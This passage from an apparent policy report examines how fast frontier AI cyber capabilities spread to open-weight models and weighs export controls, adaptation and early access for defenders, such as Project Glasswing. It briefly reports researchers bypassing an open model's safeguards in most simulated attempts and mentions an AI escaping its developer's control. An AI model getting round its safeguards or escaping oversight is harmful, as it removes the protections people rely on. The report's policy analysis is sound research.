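Part of the variation comes from the day chosen to measure the lag. Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Lags on release day also vary, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. An average over many days, such as Epoch's, is a safer guide than the lag of any one release.

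Most of these estimates probably understate how long a capability takes to spread after it first exists. Raschka measures from a closed model's public release, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a finished model to itself for three months and an open model matches it four months after its release, the full lag is seven months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests.

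Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This trend deserves some suspicion, because Pilz and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect open models to pull ahead while the biggest spenders keep their weights private, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy for open models.

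A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, yet was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This is compatible with AISI's figure of four to seven months, since a model can be a few months behind and far weaker if the leading models have just improved sharply.

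### One capability, several lags

The case of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell when another model has matched a model's cyber abilities. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing Z.ai's newest open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also quote CAISI's separate assessment of the model.

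That suggests a lag of about five months, shorter than Barry's six to seven for the same model. The two claims use different standards. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks without human help. Barry took GLM-5.3's overall cyber score and found when the best closed models had scored the same. A model can be good enough to do dangerous work before it equals the first model that did that work.

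If Z.ai's own results are right, it has closed the gap with Mythos 5, Anthropic's later restricted model, in finding security flaws but not in exploiting them. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%, and in a six-hour trial it completed 130 attack-development tasks, against 247 for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these figures when CNA reported them.

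Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was also further behind in some areas than others. Raschka put it 95 days behind on general ability at release. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A developer deciding whether to withhold a particular capability would therefore be wrong to assume that the general lag applies to it.

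Hardware adds a further delay for some users. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Someone who must use a home computer, perhaps to avoid a cloud provider's attention, may have to wait several months longer than someone who can rent a cluster.

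### What shortens the lag

Competitors can develop the same capability independently. Leading companies have tried to slow them by publishing less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that improvements now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change companies.

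GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can improve an existing model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. It said both used the same base model and that the new cyber abilities came from further training in longer and more varied task environments. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar. Toner worries about a more extreme case, in which a new technique suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Society would then have no time to prepare, however carefully companies had handled their newest models.

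Distillation is a cheaper route, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It requires only the access that any customer has. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyber attacks. This could be because closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so anyone copying their answers would learn much less about attacking than about ordinary programming. The joint test did not settle whether Moonshot trained the model this way. If this explanation is right, a closed model's safeguards slow the spread of the blocked capabilities even among people who never use that model. General release still gives imitators the material they need to copy the model's other capabilities.

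Stealing a model's parameters can remove the lag for the thief, because the copy has the full abilities of the original. Pilz and colleagues consider competitors, states and major terrorist groups capable of attempting such a theft. A government that steals a model has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, so it may not help anyone else. A leak onto the internet, like that of Meta's Llama, makes the model available to others as well.

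The most important route in 2026 has been release by a foreign company. In mid-August, Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3 about two weeks later, after security assessments, and would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

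Raschka's data give a rough idea of how much foreign releases shorten the lag. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag on this measure would have been nearly twice as long, but still only about six months.

### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced chips are the main tool governments have used to lengthen the lag between countries. Toner considers them useless for preventing someone from running eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She therefore sees them as better suited to limiting who reaches the frontier than to stopping the spread of a fixed capability, which they do little to prevent.

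The most ambitious attempt was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. A few close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most countries could buy only limited quantities, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open weights, so it would not have affected the releases that do most to shorten the lag today.

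In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the framework, saying the rules burdened American firms and damaged relations with friendly countries. Older licence requirements for sales to China stayed in force. In January 2026 the department relaxed some of these, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The government can also apply export controls to a model itself, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

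It is difficult to tell how long the chip controls have delayed Chinese developers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released five months earlier, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models' scores are close, with overlapping margins of error. Chinese developers seem to have worked with much less computing power, which was the aim of the controls, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. Without the controls, they might have been closer or ahead.

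### Extending the lag or using it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls for nonproliferation. It proposes tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft and building safeguards into models, so that terrorists never get AI capable of helping with a catastrophic attack. It argues that some groups would certainly try such an attack, that current defences cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions of people.

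Toner accepts all of that and still thinks indefinite nonproliferation is the wrong goal. Because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, the controls would have to cover more people every year and would work less well. She would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to make society more resilient. Preparing for cyber attacks could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure, adding new defensive tools to widely used software, and planning for recovery. Preparing for biological attacks could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

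She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, and she supports the current practice of keeping frontier models private for a time. The other is to recognise a dangerous capability earlier, which doesn't require rivals to cooperate and lets preparation begin as soon as there is a clear forecast. If open models will match a capability five months after it appears, forecasting it three months in advance gives defenders eight months, provided they act on the forecast. She therefore values trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons.

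Bernardi and colleagues make a related case for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. Adaptation can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a cyber attack on a hospital, this might mean prosecuting the sellers of attack tools, patching the hospital's software and keeping backups. They want adaptation to complement controls on AI rather than replace them, but expect these controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

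In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more worried about the harm the controls themselves would do. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so a drastic intervention that failed could leave society less resilient. They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new technology. Slow adoption does not obviously favour resilience over delay, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt better defences, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out.

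The case for restricting access is stronger where defences take much longer to build than the lag allows. Software companies can fix some flaws within a five-month lag, but that is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues say that if someone designs a toxic agent with one AI model, even a more advanced model may not find a cure. They think governments should watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and be ready to restrict their spread early.

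Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. The measured lags support this if it means that governments can't do so permanently. Whether it is still worth restricting access for several months depends on what defenders can do in that time.

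Toner suspects that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. But a delay that long would be at least twice most of the lags measured in 2026, so achieving it would take much more than restraint by the leading American companies.

Toner also acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval, she is pessimistic that society could adapt. Even with one threat at a time, the buffer might be too short or the necessary changes too hard. She also does not extend the argument to loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. People have often adapted to criminals misusing tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable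 than they are. A system that escaped its developer's control could also do harm before any rival had copied it, and the diffusion lag would then offer no protection.

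## Does holding a model back help defenders more than attackers?

Even a lag of several months protects people only if defenders fix something in that time. Attackers can use the same months to get the capability another way, so withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers.

### What software security learned about delay

The software industry has long faced a similar choice. Someone who finds a security flaw in a widely used program can publish it immediately, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the program's vendor and give it time to write a fix, known as a patch.

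*Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. It finds that the best policy is a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write a patch and a reason to do it. Publishing a flaw immediately alerts attackers before users can fix it. But a vendor that expects permanent secrecy has less reason to hurry, and its users stay exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

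A deadline like this works if attackers do not already know about the flaw and the vendor can patch it before anyone else finds it. Most users must also install the patch before attackers can discover the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is undermining all three conditions, because many people can now search for the same flaws cheaply.

Events in November 2026 support them. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which another researcher independently discovered a flaw that AI tools had already found. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. A week later, Hackaday reported that a research firm had published a flaw in Java early because the details had leaked, a month after a leak forced PHP's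 developers to rush out a fix. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

Even if keeping individual flaws secret no longer gives defenders much of a head start, getting the AI model first could give them one. Landolt and colleagues ask how long a lab should give defenders exclusive access to it.

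### Why equal access can favour attackers

In their model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability *κ* that depends on which AI model it has. A step therefore takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues use these estimates for two successive Anthropic models:

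| Step | Weekly chance of success with Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

If both sides have Opus 4.6, the attacker needs an average of 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks to prepare an attack. The defender needs 13.2 weeks to release a patch, including one week for the release itself. If both get Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7.1 weeks and the defender 10.2, so the attacker's lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to about 3. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the patch comes out 1.5 weeks before the attacker is ready.

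These averages leave out parts of the full model, where an attacker can also work backwards from a released patch and both sides choose which flaw to work on. Releasing a patch also doesn't protect everyone immediately. Landolt and colleagues assume that users take nine weeks to install it, based on the average time software companies take to deal with known flaws, and that AI doesn't shorten this delay.

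When the attacker and defender always have the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks by about a quarter but barely changes the defender's losses, which fall from 13.8 to 13.2. A loss of 1 is the damage from a week-long attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the losses fall to 9.5. The defender's losses depend mostly on the gap between the two sides, and hardly at all on how capable their shared model is.

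The lab weighs this benefit against the cost of delaying its public release. For Mythos Preview, its best choice is to give defenders exclusive access for 12 weeks if they have one flaw to handle, or 24 weeks if they have two. Landolt and colleagues also tested four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, drawing 150 random sets of capability estimates for each. Early access for defenders was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the upgrade. In the remaining draws, the best choice was either immediate public release or withholding the model from both sides.

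Those percentages are weaker evidence about the real world than they seem, because nobody has measured the weekly probabilities behind them. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate those probabilities from benchmark results while playing five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The random draws cover only the range over which the five disagreed. Because the same model played all five, their estimates may share errors that this range doesn't reflect. The researchers also assumed the lab's cost of delay, setting it at a level where the lab would face a real choice.

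Whether the defender falls behind depends on the estimated chances of success as well as on its extra steps. With the estimates for GPT-4o, the defender would release a patch after about 35 weeks, more than four weeks before the attacker was ready. The attacker finishes first with later models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chance of successfully testing a patch only triples. If models had improved equally at both tasks, a public release would have posed less risk to defenders.

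Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot get a comparable model until the lab releases its own. Their window lasts 168 days, and open-weight models take about that long to catch up, so a real attacker might find a substitute before the window ends.

### When attackers find substitutes first

Commey starts from this possibility. His model covers sophisticated adversaries (such as state agencies and organised criminals), defenders, and opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders and sophisticated adversaries can both look for substitutes for a withheld AI model.

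Each group finds substitutes at a constant average rate *λ*, so its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at the outset would have given it to everyone, so access after a year would be 39 percentage points higher among adversaries and 50 points higher among defenders. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

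The same formula can support the opposite conclusion. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' access as to the defenders'. Nobody has measured either rate, and the open-weight lag is only a rough guide to them.

Since release also helps opportunistic attackers, Commey compares the four policies (controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions) by adding up each policy's benefits and subtracting the harm from attacks. He also subtracts a one-off amount for any loss from being unable to recall the weights.

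At Commey's starting values, early access for defenders scores best at −1.07, just ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and open weights with few restrictions score −1.96. The best early-access window lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

Commey then varied 13 assumptions at once and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards won in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access depends heavily on particular assumptions:

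| Assumption | Controlled access wins when it is in its lowest quarter | In its highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Lasting losses that controlled access can itself cause | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The argument about delay concerns the first of these, but the harm from opportunists and the benefits of wider access affect the result more. Someone could agree with Commey about sophisticated adversaries and still want to withhold the model because they think casual misuse would be severe.

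These shares count combinations drawn from ranges that the person running the model chooses, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins in only 7.7% of cases when Commey narrows the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widens them, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%). Some wins also mean very little, since early access for defenders led by less than 0.01 in 118 of the 642 combinations where it came first.

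The strong result for open weights with safeguards depends on how well those safeguards work after release. Commey assumes that sophisticated users remove them, but that they still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse at his starting values, and between 30% and 85% in the main set of combinations. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards easily, which suggests caution about the higher figures, though a casual attacker might still not bother to try.

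### How likely is a head start?

Early access helps most if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this:

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

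Suppose *μ* is 2.5 a year, Commey's starting value, and *λ* is 3 a year. Defenders then need almost five months on average, and adversaries need four. With no time limit, defenders win 2.5/5.5 of the time, or about 45%. A 30-day window is 0.082 years, which makes the second part of the formula 0.36 and the chance of a head start 17%. The first row below gives these results, and the other rows change one rate at a time.

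| Defenders' rate (*μ*) | Adversaries' rate (*λ*) | 30 days | Three months | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 17% | 34% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% | 72% |
| 12 | 3 | 57% | 78% | 80% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The adversaries' rate of 3 per year, or four months on average, roughly matches the measured lag of open-weight models and is much higher than Commey's starting value of 0.95. The defenders' rate of 12 per year, or one month on average, is higher than any he tested.

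In the table, slowing the adversaries to less than a third of their speed raises the chance of a head start over a 30-day window by only one percentage point, because even at full speed they usually wouldn't find a substitute before the window closes. Speeding up the defenders raises it by 40 points. A developer planning a short window would therefore do better to help its partners write and install patches than to make its model harder to copy. Over a long window, slowing adversaries also helps a lot.

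The formula treats the defenders as one representative organisation, so it does not measure how much of the world's software they protect. It also counts a patch that arrives a day after the public release as a failure, although that patch would still prevent later attacks.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began the largest real test of early access, Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June it announced that it would add about 150 more from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that, for most of these partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small group of partners can protect many more people because a patch to shared software helps everyone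 who installs it.

The model quickly found many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, and found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated.

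Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest example of a defender benefiting from early access to a model. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla therefore fixed the 271 flaws before the public could use the model that found them.

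Mozilla may have removed less danger than the figure of 271 implies. Firefox 150's official security notice listed more than 40 vulnerabilities and credited Claude with only three, so SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were less serious. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also not a controlled test, because Mozilla's team had been working on the problem since February and may have become better at using AI to search for flaws.

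### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Outside companies like Mozilla, patches came slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day disclosure period remained and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged adding to the work of an overloaded community. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

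Anthropic keeps a public count of reported flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

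The proportion of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the backlog grew too. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched 532, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. The backlog isn't only made up of recent reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those early reports, more than five months later. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent over 1,000 of the early reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request.

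These figures suggest that Commey's starting value for defenders is too high for open-source software. If maintainers patch flaws at a constant rate, fixing 39% in five and a half months corresponds to a *μ* of about 1.1 a year, less than half of his 2.5. The rate at which users are protected would be lower still, because a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

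Anthropic gave a much more encouraging figure in May, when it wrote that high- or critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. But the programme was then less than two months old, and the average could not include flaws that were still unpatched. Two weeks may be typical for the reports that maintainers have dealt with, while many others are still waiting.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a harsher outside analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He found that 1,654 of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. He counted only 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 patches Anthropic claims. The two counts of fixes come from different parts of Anthropic's records, and the company had not replied to the magazine's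 questions by publication.

The reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic's security firms had confirmed a far higher share, 94.2% of reviewed findings, as valid. cURL may be unrepresentative, but the firms' figure also makes the programme look more useful than it is, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix.

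Slow reporting reduces the defenders' head start. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers might too. Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws waiting to be reported in May, and it still described human review as its main bottleneck in October. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck but shifts the review work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

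Companies fixing their own code did much better, even with a weaker model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies being able to change their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that owning the code and having enough people to fix it may matter more than having the most capable model.

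Landolt and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. When they varied each capability in turn, the speed of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the defender's losses. Some defenders are now trying to shorten testing. Canonical, which maintains the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security. Those customers get protection earlier but accept a greater risk that a patch breaks something.

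### Did early access reduce attacks?

Patching a flaw helps only if attackers would otherwise have used it, and they never use most flaws. Hackaday reported that about 95,000 vulnerabilities received official identification numbers in 2026 by mid-November, while the US government added only around 200 to its list of those known to be exploited. A programme could therefore fix hundreds of flaws without preventing any attacks, although fixing even one could prevent a disaster.

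Garrity notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing, and takes this as a sign that the programme has underdelivered. It could also mean that the programme worked, because maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws before attackers learned about them. GPT-2's delayed release was hard to judge for the same reason. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether criminals were finding and using similar flaws in software that Anthropic had not scanned.

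Anthropic's two updates on the programme contain almost no data on attacks. The main exception is the case of a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The May update also gives no total for how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws had been fixed. Anthropic withholds most details so that attackers cannot use them. This is reasonable while the flaws are unpatched, but it means outsiders cannot check the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company was simply asking people to trust it.

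It's also hard to separate the effect of early access from the general rise in AI-assisted security work, because there is no comparison group of similar organisations that did not get the model. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, including over 1,400 in October, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools with much of the increase in flaws found and fixed, but the figures do not show how much came from restricted models and how much from models that anyone could buy.

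Anthropic admitted its partners in stages, so researchers could compare the first 50 with the next 150 during April and May, when only the first group had access. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose each group for particular reasons. But if both groups published how many serious flaws they fixed and how many break-ins they suffered, those figures would be a far better guide than the number of flaws found.

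The timing was favourable to defenders at first. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model arrived after about five months. Partners such as Mozilla had several months before then to fix their own products. But even by November, open-source maintainers had finished less than a fifth of the work Anthropic had sent them.

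### Choosing which defenders get access

Policy researchers call the general approach differential access. Its supporters object that developers usually decide how far to restrict a capability by asking how people could misuse it, without asking which defenders need it. Supporters would instead promote low-risk security tools widely, vet the users of riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a very small group that still includes some defenders.

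The organisations best able to use an advanced model are often not the ones in most danger. A large software company has the staff to test patches and keep the model secure. A small hospital may lack the staff for either, although people could die if it were attacked. Early access for the software company helps the hospital only if the hospital is exposed by a flaw in a product the company maintains and somebody at the hospital installs the patch. It does not fix a badly configured network or an old device that no longer receives updates.

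A developer or government agency could get round this by keeping a highly capable system under tight control and using it to test other organisations' defences. The hospital would receive a list of weaknesses and advice on repairing them, without having to operate or protect the system. But it would still need somebody to make the repairs, which Glasswing's results suggest would be the slowest part.

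OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a less restrictive form of differential access than Glasswing's original arrangement, under which Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it offered the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, so people could still use the model's other abilities. It planned to use Daybreak to widen access with looser cyber safeguards.

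Any programme that vets defenders has trouble reaching enough of them. Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations after its June expansion, whereas Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Admitting more of them protects more software, but makes it more likely that one will leak or misuse the model. Commey argues that maintainers across many projects find problems that a few central teams would miss, because they know their own code and the conditions in which people use it.

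A developer's own interests could make early access too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues expect a lab to end it too soon, because the delay burdens the lab while defenders get most of the benefit. Commey points out that restricting access can also be profitable, since it protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer. A company might therefore keep a model restricted after the security benefit has ended and call the restriction a safety measure.

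Commey would therefore tie early access to results, such as tested patches, coverage of important open-source software, and help for organisations that could not otherwise release fixes. He would also reconsider the decision if a comparable foreign model appeared or defenders failed to provide the promised protection. Under that approach, GLM-5.3's release would have prompted a review of who still benefited from the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

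## What is lost when access is delayed or narrowed?

While Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, other software maintainers couldn't use it, and neither could anyone who would have used it for work unrelated to security. The benefits they missed are the main argument for letting the market set release dates.

A company that expects a rival to launch something similar next month has a reason to launch now, at a price customers will accept. Users get the tool sooner and can switch if their supplier raises its prices or blocks something they need. Developers learn from customers what a model is good for, which nobody can fully predict. Buyers already have a wide choice. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers.

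### How fast do prices fall?

AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI tracked the per-token price of the cheapest model that could reach given scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. The data end in February 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they work through a problem at length before answering.

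In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a much slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They priced a whole benchmark run, so a model that used more tokens counted as more expensive. They also studied a later period and far more models. When Epoch checked whether token use distorted its own results, it found that the cost of running a benchmark fell almost as fast as token prices. The different periods may therefore explain much of the gap.

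Zhu estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed across all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. The price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or by 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores. It did not fall between January and July 2026, and Zhu could not tell from the data whether the price of a completed task had fallen.

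The last column of this table shows how much more buyers would pay on any given day if every price cut came a month late.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Extra cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of the cheapest model at a given score | 50-fold (median) | 39% |
| Emberson and Roodman, via Zhu | Cost of completing a task | 13-fold | 24% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 14% to 21% |
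| Zhu | Token price at a given capability, across all models | 1.7-fold | 4% |

Delaying a single model would cost buyers less than this, because other companies would keep launching theirs. But release dates still affect prices. In Zhu's data, the whole fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, while the prices of existing models barely moved. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5.

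Several of these launches were of cheap models, which a rule aimed at the most capable models might not affect. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but showed almost no trend for flagships. The paper is a single-author preprint, so it deserves less weight, but its results suggest that delaying only flagships would preserve much of the price competition, provided companies could still release their smaller models.

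Competition also explains only part of the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in open-weight prices to technical progress, and treat any faster fall among other models as a sign of competition. On graduate-level science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. On competition mathematics, the figures were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The margins of error overlap on both tests, so competition may have contributed a lot or very little. Technical progress would continue during a short delay in release, although over several years competition also gives developers a reason to look for cheaper methods.

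### OpenAI's case for releasing often

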